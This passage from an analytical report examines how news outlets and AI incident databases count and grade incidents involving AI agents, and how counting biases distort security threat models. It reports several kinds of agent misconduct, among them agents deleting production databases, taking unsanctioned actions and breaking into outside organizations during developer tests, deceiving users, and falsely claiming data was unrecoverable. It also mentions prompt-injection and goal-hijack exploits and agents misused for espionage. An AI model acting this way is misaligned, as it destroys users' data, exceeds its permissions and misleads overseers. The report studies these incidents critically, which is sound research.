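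Even a post that a model wrote may reflect the wishes of the agent's owner. An owner can dictate the text, suggest a topic, give the agent a rebellious personality or leave it to post on a schedule. Only the last is much evidence of what agents do unprompted, and a screenshot looks the same in all four cases. The prompt and the session log would usually show which case it was, but people rarely publish them with the screenshot.

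### How much of the news is repetition

Studies from before the current AI boom suggest that most news stories add little to what others have already reported. The Pew Research Center's *How News Happens* (2010) followed six major stories through 53 news outlets in Baltimore for a week in 2009 and found that 83% of the reports contained no new information. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), by Lewis, Williams and Franklin of Cardiff University, examined 2,207 domestic news items from five British national newspapers and concluded that 60% came wholly or mainly from news agencies or public relations material.

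These figures are too old, and the stories they cover too different, to show how much of the coverage of AI incidents is copied. Copying may be more common for incidents, since few reporters can see an agent's logs. But technology reporters may have more expertise than a general newsroom, which could reduce it. The figures still suggest that the heavily derivative coverage of GTG-1002 was fairly ordinary.

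### How far the corrections travelled

ESET and the Royal Aeronautical Society put their corrections on the original page, where anyone who traced the claim back would find them. Other outlets also reported PromptLock's real origin within days. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* also distinguished the prototype from cases in which criminals had used AI for extortion, so readers could see that some of the threat was real.

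MIT Sloan's correction was less informative. Church's article, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer mentions the 80% figure. In an editor's note, the school says it removed references to a working paper that "is being updated following recent reviews", but doesn't mention the figure or explain what was wrong with it. Someone who had already used the number in a presentation would have no clear reason to take it out.

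Several outlets left the 80% claim uncorrected after MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. In March 2026, neither Sivesind's story nor the TechRadar story that repeated the claim had a correction, even though the same TechRadar writer had also reported the withdrawal. Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* still presented the figure as recent research in August 2026, months after the withdrawal. News outlets have no equivalent of the recall notices that intelligence agencies attach to discredited reports, so each editor has to notice a withdrawal and remember which old stories relied on the paper.

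## How databases turn reports into counted incidents

Databases of AI incidents are useful archives because they lead readers to the documents behind an event. The number of entries is much weaker evidence, because it depends on where database editors look, how they divide one disclosure into incidents, and which companies the press follows. No database lets analysts compare that number with how much people use AI agents. Analysts also keep counting an entry for years after someone creates it, while news editors rarely go back to old stories.

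### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

In the second version of their editors' guide, from October 1, 2026, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask five questions about a possible incident:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

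For the third question, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, so AI doesn't have to be the main cause. For the fourth, a near miss counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot meets that test, but a robot that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. An agent about to delete a database is therefore more likely to be recorded if an engineer stops it than if its own safeguard does. This makes the incident database a poor source for estimating how often safeguards work.

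One adequate source is enough for the fifth question. Editors prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure. Their second choice is an independent report with clear sourcing, and their third is a local or specialized source with facts that nobody else has. A firsthand social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. Because preserving it is enough, one customer's uncorroborated post can create an incident that counts as much as one that a court has examined. The top category also ranks a company's account of its own model alongside an official investigation, although Atherton and McGregor warn that primary sources can be self-protective about responsibility.

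Under the guide, editors should consider how independent each source is, how close it was to the event and how openly it explains where its information came from. Intelligence officers ask nearly the same questions before giving a grade. But the incident record has no field for the answers, so the editor's assessment of the source is usually lost once the entry is published.

Readers rely mainly on the wording of the title to tell whether an incident is confirmed. Under the guide, editors should use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for allegations, and state directly what a company has admitted or a court has found. In practice, they also hedge some admitted facts. The AI Incident Database's titles for the Replit deletion and the Anthropic test incidents include "Reportedly", although both companies admitted what happened. The extra caution protects people from unfair accusations but makes it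 harder to tell confirmed incidents from alleged ones.

Before adding an incident, editors search for an existing entry about the same event, using names, locations and distinctive phrases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest matches for each new report. Editors can also enter a whole campaign as one incident and a single attack within it as another, if both are useful to find separately, so anyone adding up the entries will count that attack twice.

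Under the guide, editors should stop work on an entry or revise it if later reporting undermines its central claim. If nobody can still show that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the entry. The guide has no instruction to notify people who have already downloaded the data.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD relies mostly on software to turn news reports into incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". OpenAI models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles get different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen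 partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. Finally, it compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them. The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the information.

The vote among articles counts each one separately, even if several copied the same source. The OECD entry on PromptLock, the New York University prototype, has five articles. The model labeled three as describing a hazard and mistakenly labeled two as describing an incident with real harm, so the entry is correctly classified as a hazard. Two more articles with the mistaken label would have made it an incident, even if they were copies of the first two.

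The monitor also handles corrections poorly. It collects articles for four days after an event and writes the summary when it adds the entry. This probably explains why its summary of the PocketOS deletion doesn't mention that some of the data was recovered. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A company's correction or a victim's account could therefore add to the count instead of correcting the first entry.

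A possible example is JADEPUFFER, an attacker that reportedly used an AI agent to run ransomware. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), dated July 1, describes encrypted and deleted database records. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), dated July 20, describes the same attacker using a flaw in the same software, Langflow, to encrypt AI model files. The summaries don't make clear whether the second entry is a new event or a later discovery about the first, though these may well be two attacks because the damage differs.

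Hedges also tend to disappear. The full title of the first JADEPUFFER entry calls it the "First Fully Autonomous" attack of its kind, whereas in the AI Incident Database the operator "Reportedly Targeted" a database. The title of the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) also presents Anthropic's attribution as fact. The articles grouped under that entry include three about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude, presumably because they appeared on the same day and named the same company. The model correctly identified these articles as describing no incident, but they stayed on the list.

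A few entries describe general trends rather than events. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) reports an average of 1,968 cyberattacks a week on organizations in 2025. The OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026) covers another trend. In a simple count, each has the same weight as a company losing its database, although Atherton and McGregor's guide would normally exclude both because an editor can't resolve them into identifiable events.

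Even the size of the monitor's output is unclear. The OECD's methodology page puts it at around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another, or about 3,700 and 11,000 a year. One of the figures may be out of date.

### MIT's tracker and the Agent Incident Registry

MIT's tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and classifies them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which sent two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. The model first summarized the incident and sorted it by cause and type of risk, then rated the severity of ten kinds of harm. For the severity ratings, Mylius gave the model only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

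Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the supporting article hasn't been published yet. Better classification wouldn't correct errors in the reports themselves. If a report repeats an agent's false claim that a database can't be restored, even an excellent classifier will rate the loss as permanent.

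The Agent Incident Registry has the strictest intake process of the four. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, the press and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They excluded another 52 leads from every count because the curators couldn't fetch a source for them. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the team didn't report how often two people labeling independently would agree. The curators marked it as debatable whether the agent itself acted in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total.

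The registry's separation of realized harm from demonstrations is its most useful feature, as the breakdown shows.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack or misuse observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

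Overall, 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve realized harm. This percentage is a very poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it also depends on how many vulnerabilities security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many and agents had behaved the same, it would have fallen to about 27%.

One prolific publisher can also change the results. Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 24% of them involve realized harm. The website embracethered.com supplied 75 of these records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

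The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. In the main analysis, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involve realized harm, compared with 8% for systems that need a person's approval. Approval may prevent harm, but this difference does not establish that it does, because only two records in the approval group come from the wild or from safety failures. Nearly all the others are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which would rarely involve realized harm at any level of autonomy.

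Kumar and colleagues explain these limits carefully, but Enkrypt is less consistent on its website for the Agent Incident Registry. It warns visitors that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", yet it also offers standards bodies the data to "measure trends". According to the paper, changes over time describe only what the registry contains. Enkrypt also sorts the records by its own taxonomy of agent risks, so a customer who plans tests from the registry will be using the vendor's categories.

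### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database recorded Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure about its cybersecurity tests as three incidents. *Incident 1627* (2026), *Incident 1628* (2026) and *Incident 1629* (2026) each list the same 16 articles as reports. Adding up the three totals gives 48 reports, but there are only 16 articles, and their information about the break-ins comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, editors created a fourth incident and linked one abridged copy of the company's new assessment to all four.

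Dividing the disclosure was reasonable, since different models had attacked different organizations in different ways. But editors haven't divided similar disclosures the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity AI systems* describes a Google evaluation in which Gemini also got into three companies' systems, and the database counts this as one incident. It counts the UK AI Security Institute's tests as one incident too, although its *Claude Mythos 5* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in them.

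| Disclosure | Incidents | Reports for each | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's tests, as disclosed in July 2026 | 3 | 16 | Break-ins at three organizations |
| Google's test | 1 | 1 | Break-ins at three companies |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | 1 | 4 | 19 unsanctioned actions |
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | 1 | 34 | About 30 targets, with a few successful break-ins |
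| Anthropic's findings on criminal misuse (incident 1201) | 1 | 3 | Extortion, North Korean IT schemes and ransomware sales |

Anthropic's July disclosure and Google's disclosure report the same number of organizations that the models broke into. But someone ranking developers by number of incidents would conclude that Anthropic's tests went three times as badly as Google's.

The number of reports is an even worse guide to how serious an incident is. One entry covers a $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool. It had four reports when the GTG-1002 entry had 34. More reports on the Binance theft may follow, but reporters seem to have been more interested in the new kind of attack in GTG-1002 than in the size of the Binance loss.

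A single entry can also stand for thousands of cases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three combined many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The paper estimates that the entries represent two conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase comes from the combined entries, so it reflects what organizations published in 2025 and shows very little about how chatbots changed. Counts of agent incidents could jump in the same way if a developer published its total of accidental deletions.

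If editors don't know when an incident happened, they use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, publication. The GTG-1002 entry uses the date of Anthropic's announcement, about two months after Anthropic noticed the attack. A chart of incidents by month will therefore show peaks when companies make disclosures, even if the incidents were spread over half a year.

### Where editors look

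Editors added 109 incidents to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. In a roundup of the new entries, Atherton explains that many of the events were older and that a concentrated search of news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe shaped the selection. The largest group was 22 incidents of scams using AI-generated media. At least nine of these came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least seven of the nine dated from 2023 or 2024. Anyone who counted incidents by the month editors added them would wrongly conclude that there was an outbreak of Balkan medical scams in spring 2026, when most of those scams happened earlier.

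The search found real gaps in the database, which lacks local news in smaller languages. But the search also shows how much one editor's choice of where to look can affect the totals.

Atherton also noticed an increase in failures of agents and other workflow software, a group with seven incidents. They include the PocketOS deletion, the AWS outage involving Kiro, Claude Cowork's alleged deletion of family photos, and a case in which an agent completed a GitHub task meant to teach a new contributor. Seven such different incidents are too few to show a trend, and a similar search of software forums might have found many more.

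Totals can change without any new incidents when editors revise their labels. The October 2026 guide expanded the vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants, but it doesn't require editors to relabel old entries. The count of agent incidents could therefore rise partly because editors began using the label more consistently. Searches can also miss older entries. The Replit deletion, one of the best-known agent incidents, is labeled "LLM-integrated code assistants", but the guide's preferred term is now "AI coding assistants", so someone who searches only for the newer term may not find it.

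Large companies and English-language news are overrepresented across the databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook were each the organization using the system in about 6% of incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any other company in its sample except Alphabet. One would expect these companies to have more incidents because they have enormous numbers of users, but they also have more reporters watching them, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

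Combining databases doesn't remove this bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database to study 1,331 incidents involving children, and its sources were still mostly in English. The paper also notes that harms that build up slowly rarely produce an event that anyone reports. An agent that makes small errors in a company's accounts for a year could be more costly than one that deletes a database in nine seconds, but it is much less likely to be recorded as an incident.

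*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases favor stories that are new, emotional or deadly, so they probably miss many technical cases in which an agent deceived its user and nobody was badly hurt. If so, the public record is least complete for behavior that might warn of more serious incidents.

### Counting without a denominator

A count of incidents combines three things, which Mengesha and colleagues separate: how much people use a system, how often a use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. In its simplest form:

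recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose the use of coding agents quadruples in a year, the rate of harm per use halves, and the share of harms that databases record rises from 1% to 2%. The number of recorded incidents then quadruples (4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4), although each use is half as dangerous. A reader who sees only that number can't distinguish this from a year in which use and reporting stayed the same and each use became four times as dangerous.

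It isn't clear whether the share of incidents that get reported is rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of incidents for insurers, identifies two opposing effects. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but reporters lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. The paper's guess is that underreporting is by far the stronger effect. That seems plausible for deleted files, which are no longer news, but less plausible for break-ins by unreleased models.

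Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking a narrow question, such as how many of a certain group of users suffered a certain harm in a given year, and estimating use and harm separately to judge whether harm grew faster than use. If nobody can estimate one of the two within a factor of about a hundred, the analyst should decline to answer. They argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a constant bias affects both years equally. This is true of a constant bias, but press attention to agents changed a great deal after the summer of 2026, so comparing 2025 with 2026 would be especially risky.

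Another approach is to calculate how wrong a comparison could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method associated with Charles Manski, in which the analyst allows for every possible distribution of the missing cases. If a database lists 60 incidents for one agent and 40 for another, and half of all incidents go unrecorded, then 100 cases are missing. The first agent's share of the total could be anywhere from 30% (60 of 200), if the second agent caused all the missing cases, to 80% (160 of 200), if the first agent did. The database alone therefore can't show which agent had more incidents.

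In reality the missing cases wouldn't all belong to one product, so the true uncertainty is smaller. Still, half is probably a generous guess at the share of agent failures that reach a public database. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* concludes that the most direct way to get proper rates is to work with the organizations that run the systems, because they can count both the failures and the times nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system, which has established procedures for merging reports, states that its reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

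### One database behind several charts

MIT's tracker, a chart from Our World in Data and a newspaper story may all rest on the same entries in the AI Incident Database. MIT reclassifies the database's reports. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which took them from the database. Atherton mentions that a February 2026 Guardian article on deepfake fraud took up the analysis in an earlier roundup of the database's entries. Any mistake in the original entries would appear in all three, so their agreement doesn't give a policymaker independent confirmation of a trend.

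Our World in Data names the source of its chart and warns that the true number of incidents is probably higher. It also notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so an old copy of the chart may not match a newer one. The chart ends in 2024, before most of the agent incidents in the public record. Anyone who cites it in 2026 as evidence about agents is mostly citing incidents that involve deepfakes, chatbots and self-driving cars.

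The OECD's monitor is more independent because it gathers news for itself. If the OECD's program and the AI Incident Database's editors both find a surge in stories about agents deleting files, that is decent evidence that the surge was real. It is much weaker evidence about any one deletion, since both may have drawn on the same articles. For example, both list Anthropic's own post among their sources for the GTG-1002 campaign. The AI Incident Database's entry on the campaign links to the OECD's monitor, but this doesn't give readers a second source.

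The Agent Incident Registry also overlaps with the others, because its curators searched incident databases, among other sources. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* removed duplicates, which fixes the double counting but can't make the remaining entries independent. Anyone comparing two databases should first check how many source documents they share.

### Whether databases should grade their entries

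The editors of the AI Incident Database have good reason to collect allegations without ruling on them. Web pages may disappear while an editor waits for proof, and a small team can't investigate more than a thousand events. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as strongest as a map of documented events and public claims, and weakest when people treat it as a census. Atherton similarly argues that the Balkan search gives scattered local reports a fixed place in the record, where later researchers can compare them.

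Readers could take a low evidence grade as a finding that a victim had lied, and a high one as a finding that a company was at fault. Editors would also need to revisit grades as new evidence appeared. These are reasonable worries, but without grades, people who count the entries give them all equal weight.

Among the four databases, the Agent Incident Registry's confidence label comes closest to a grade. Curators rate a record "high" if it rests on a source such as a vendor, a researcher, a court or a regulator, and can accept a secondary report as "medium" when they can't get the originating source. They rated 457 records high and 30 medium. The label reflects how close the source is to the event and leaves out much of what the Admiralty code covers, so a vendor's unchecked account of its own failure can get the same "high" rating as a court's finding.

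Even this crude label is informative. When Kumar and colleagues restrict their main analysis to high-confidence records, the total falls from 336 to 314, and the number with realized harm falls from 81 to 70. So half of the 22 medium-confidence records involve realized harm, compared with 22% of the high-confidence records. This is probably because researchers document their own demonstrations thoroughly, while the public often hears about actual losses secondhand. Records of realized harm therefore tend to have weaker sourcing than the rest, and readers can see this only because the curators recorded their confidence in each record.

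The AI Incident Database could go further without issuing verdicts if its editors added a source descriptor to each entry. Three short fields would record the originating source, what that source could see, and whether anyone had confirmed the claim from separate evidence. For the Anthropic incidents, editors would list Anthropic as the source, its own transcripts as what it could see, and no separate confirmation so far. Readers who want an Admiralty grade could then assign one, much as Ackerman and Pinson did for the sources behind a terrorism database. At ten minutes an entry, filling in the fields for the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 would have taken about 18 hours.

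## What the flaws do to threat models

Security teams use incidents in a threat model to show that a route to harm exists, to estimate how often it leads to harm, and to decide which defenses to fund first. The public record is often enough to show that a route exists. It can't be used to estimate how often the route leads to harm, so it is a poor basis for ranking defenses.

### What cases can and can't establish

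A single well-supported case is enough to show that a route to harm exists. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, showed that AI agents can break into a real company's production systems.

A better-documented case can also replace a weaker one. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report was long the best-known evidence that attackers could turn a coding agent against governments, but nobody outside Anthropic confirmed it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies over roughly seven weeks from late December 2025. This time, investigators recovered a forensic record. Someone who distrusts the GTG-1002 report can therefore drop it and still keep this kind of attack in the threat model.

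Several weak cases can together establish a route if they are independent. Suppose ten unconnected users describe the same failure, and each account has a 30% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If all ten accounts repeat one post, the chance is still 30%.

Even hundreds of reported cases aren't enough to estimate how often incidents happen. Suppose a list contains 300 accidental deletions from one year. If people ran 10 billion agent sessions that year and half of all accidental deletions became public, one happened in about every 17 million sessions. If people ran 10 million sessions and 1% of the deletions became public, the rate was three in 1,000, which is 50,000 times higher. Careful grading would barely narrow this range, because even if a third of the 300 entries turned out to be false, both estimates would fall by only a third.

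An incorrect estimate of how often attacks involve AI can be worse than no estimate. A company that believed the withdrawn claim linking AI to 80% of ransomware attacks might have bought specialized AI defenses with money it needed for ordinary backups.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* suggests users could query its data to test whether "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". Goal hijacking means redirecting an agent to serve an attacker's purpose. A query would show only how common goal hijacking is among the registry's own records.

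### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software security risks, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they illustrate the risks with named cases and write, "These are not theoretical risks." They don't label which cases harmed anyone.

The Replit deletion, their example of a rogue agent, was a real loss, though Lemkin later recovered the data. Their example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit that Ezell and colleagues attribute to red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. Their example of an agent running an attacker's code involves the agent AutoGPT. In a later presentation, *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) credits that exploit to a group called Positive Security.

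The announcement names no case for four of the ten risks. One of these is cascading failure, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others. Sotiropoulos's presentation illustrates it with a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and causes other agents to shut down systems, but gives no date, organization or source. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* still counts such collapses among "documented incidents over the past year", and describes the risk list as built from real incidents rather than theory.

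Demonstrations belong in a list of possible attacks. If researchers can make Copilot leak data, a company that uses Copilot should plan for it. But if the demonstrations aren't labeled, readers can easily mistake them for a history of losses and assume that all ten risks are already common.

OWASP's incident round-ups have the same problem. OWASP (2025) states that its review of the second quarter of 2025 includes both documented exploits and research, but it numbers all 14 entries as exploits and describes them in the same format. Exploit 8 is ViKing, a system that makes fraudulent phone calls. OWASP dates it to April 2025, lists financial institutions and individuals as affected, and reports a high success rate in deceiving people. But ViKing comes from a research paper, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), which built the system and tested it on volunteers.

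The round-ups are also selective. OWASP says its review of early 2026 was not designed to be exhaustive, but SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* claims the review shows attacks "rapidly evolving from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". Editors who pick out major cases can show that such attacks happened, but they would need to select cases consistently to show a trend.

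### When a vote and a count disagree

In August 2026 OWASP used incident data in a ranking for the first time, in a separate top ten for software built on large language models. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave 75% of the weight to a vote by security practitioners and 25% to the incident data.

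The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP kept it in first place, explaining that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the data, and rose from ninth to seventh.

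OWASP's explanation that defenses keep the number of successful attacks low is plausible, and it would be foolish to remove defenses because they worked. But the count would also be low if few attackers tried prompt injection, if victims failed to notice it, or if databases recorded it under another name. Counts of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, OWASP can treat a high count as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defenses, so the data can hardly ever weaken the case for a risk that practitioners already fear.

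The published order also can't come from a weighted average of the two rankings. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so its weighted average was at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti says the vote and data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If it was second in both, its average was 2, which should have put it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may have used the size of each risk's vote instead of its rank, or made an exception for prompt injection.

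It is also unclear how many of the 7,714 "real-world AI security incidents" in OWASP (2026) harmed anyone. ReversingLabs, another security company, says they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that software classifiers sorted them. Vulnerability databases record flaws that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In the Agent Incident Registry, only two of 199 disclosed vulnerabilities involved realized harm. If OWASP's collection is similar, much of the data measures where researchers find flaws. Misinformation may rank highly partly because one source covers AI harms in general.

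Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This risk rose from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the voters had probably read about many of the same incidents, such as the Replit deletion, and so weren't giving fully independent opinions.

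Other lists make counting even easier. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index of more than 7,000 entries, maps each entry to OWASP's categories and lets visitors filter the list by clicking on charts. Its main table has a column for severity but none for source quality or whether anyone was harmed.

### How MITRE labels its evidence

MITRE does better in ATLAS, its catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 it began to label each technique with the level of evidence for it, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains:

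- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels would have prevented much of the confusion over OWASP's examples. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by label to help them prioritize threats. The labels are less suited to prioritizing threats, because a technique that attackers have used once gets the same "realized" label as one they have used thousands of times. The definition of "realized" also doesn't require a second source for the real incident, so a technique could in principle qualify based on one company's account alone.

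Other people's descriptions of the ATLAS catalog can omit its labels. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, says ATLAS contains 57 "real-world" case studies. One is titled *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, which sounds like an outage, but the attackers were a red team.

MITRE has also used incidents to choose defenses. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) reports that a team analyzed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If every known route to a company's data passes through one step, blocking that step is a good idea even if nobody knows how often attackers use each route. But "likeliest" in the title is a claim about frequency, and the incidents can show only which techniques were common among the cases MITRE examined.

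Anthropic has used the GTG-1002 case to argue that MITRE's older ATT&CK catalog should cover AI systems that coordinate an attack and decide what to do next. One good example is enough to add a technique to a catalog, and Anthropic had direct access to the sessions. But the argument depends on Claude having worked with little human intervention, which is one of the less certain claims in Anthropic's report.

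### Recounting 21 agent incidents

The mix of threats in a database can change considerably depending on how incidents are counted. The recount below uses a convenience sample of 21 incidents, numbered between 1028 and 1633, from the AI Incident Database's page on AI agent systems. It leaves out one entry in that range, about layoffs at Meta, because its title is more about the company's selection process than an agent's actions. The classification relies mainly on titles.

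- **Accidents and other unrequested actions in ordinary use:** 1028, 1152, 1373, 1424, 1433, 1441, 1469, 1470, 1471 and 1542. They range from the Replit deletion to an unauthorized purchase for $31.43.
- **Misuse:** 1201, 1263, 1556, 1578 and 1586. These include GTG-1002 and a case in which someone reportedly used Morse code to trick a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in tokens.
- **Evaluation incidents:** 1604, 1613, 1627, 1628, 1629 and 1633. Agents took these actions while a developer or government body was testing them.

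The next count merges the three entries that came from Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure, on the assumption that every other entry came from a separate disclosure. The last two counts are based on whether a second source with its own access to the event has publicly confirmed both the event and an agent's role in it.

| Count | Accidents | Misuse | Evaluation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
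| All entries | 10 (48%) | 5 (24%) | 6 (29%) | 21 |
| One per originating disclosure | 10 (53%) | 5 (26%) | 4 (21%) | 19 |
| A clear second independent source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A clear or possible second source | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

Only the Replit deletion and the attack on Hugging Face clearly pass the test for a second source. Five disclosures don't pass on the public evidence: GTG-1002, Anthropic's July disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the PocketOS deletion and the data exposure at Meta. The other 12 are uncertain because nobody has traced their sources for this recount. Five of those 12 have only one report in the database, so the number that pass is probably well below the maximum of 14.

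Merging entries from the same disclosure reduces the share of evaluation incidents from 29% to 21%. Requiring clear independent confirmation has a much larger effect because it leaves only two incidents, neither involving misuse. A threat model based on those two would include no attackers, even though the Mexican breach shows that misuse is a real threat. Independent confirmation is a good test of whether an event happened, but it favors events whose victims are willing to speak publicly.

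Counting news reports instead of incidents would distort the mix in another way. The 21 entries list 135 reports, and half of them belong to evaluation incidents, largely because the same 16 articles appear under all three of Anthropic's July entries. Accidents make up nearly half of the incidents but only 18% of the reports.

The sample is too small to estimate the mix of agent incidents in general, and moving one case to another category changes both shares by about five percentage points. The same page lists about ten cases of misuse after the cutoff, including reported attacks on government systems in Taiwan and Thailand, so a sample from the autumn of 2026 would contain more attackers. Another person might classify some entries differently, such as the trading bot, which was both the attacker's tool and target.

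### Which threats the record exaggerates or misses

These biases make some risks look larger than they are and others smaller, so a threat modeler can't correct for them by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

| Threat | Likely bias | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted files and databases | Over-represented | Users notice quickly and can post screenshots |
| Misuse of models whose developers publish reports | Over-represented | The developer can read the sessions and disclose what it finds |
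| Agents attacking outsiders during tests | Over-represented since mid-2026 | Developers searched their old logs after the Hugging Face attack |
| Flaws that researchers demonstrate | Over-represented in security lists | Researchers publish them whether or not anyone exploits them |
| Silent loss or corruption of data | Under-represented | Users may not notice until the logs have expired |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Under-represented | No developer can monitor copies that people run themselves |
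| Incidents settled privately | Under-represented | A supplier and its customer may both prefer to keep quiet |
| Attacks that defenses stop | Under-represented | They leave no damage for anyone to report |

Nobody has measured these biases, and the table is based mostly on how people discover and disclose incidents. Open-weight models are probably the clearest case. Check Point Research notes that GTG-1002's activity was discovered only because Anthropic monitors its own service. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, a victim might still have found the intrusion, but Anthropic couldn't have reported it.

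The record can therefore make the most closely monitored models look like the most dangerous. Two of the five misuse entries in the sample come from Anthropic's own reports.

Developers' own figures are sometimes more informative than counts of news stories because they come with a denominator. Anthropic reports that the share of medium- or high-risk actors among those it studied rose from 33% in the first half of its study period to 56% in the second. But the figure covers only actors Anthropic identified, and the share could also rise if the company got better at catching skilled attackers.

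### Why not just plan for everything possible?

A threat model is supposed to cover what could happen, so it may need little incident data. A company that waits for a public example of an attack before defending against it may be its first victim. Attackers can also switch to another method if companies defend only against last year's most common attack.

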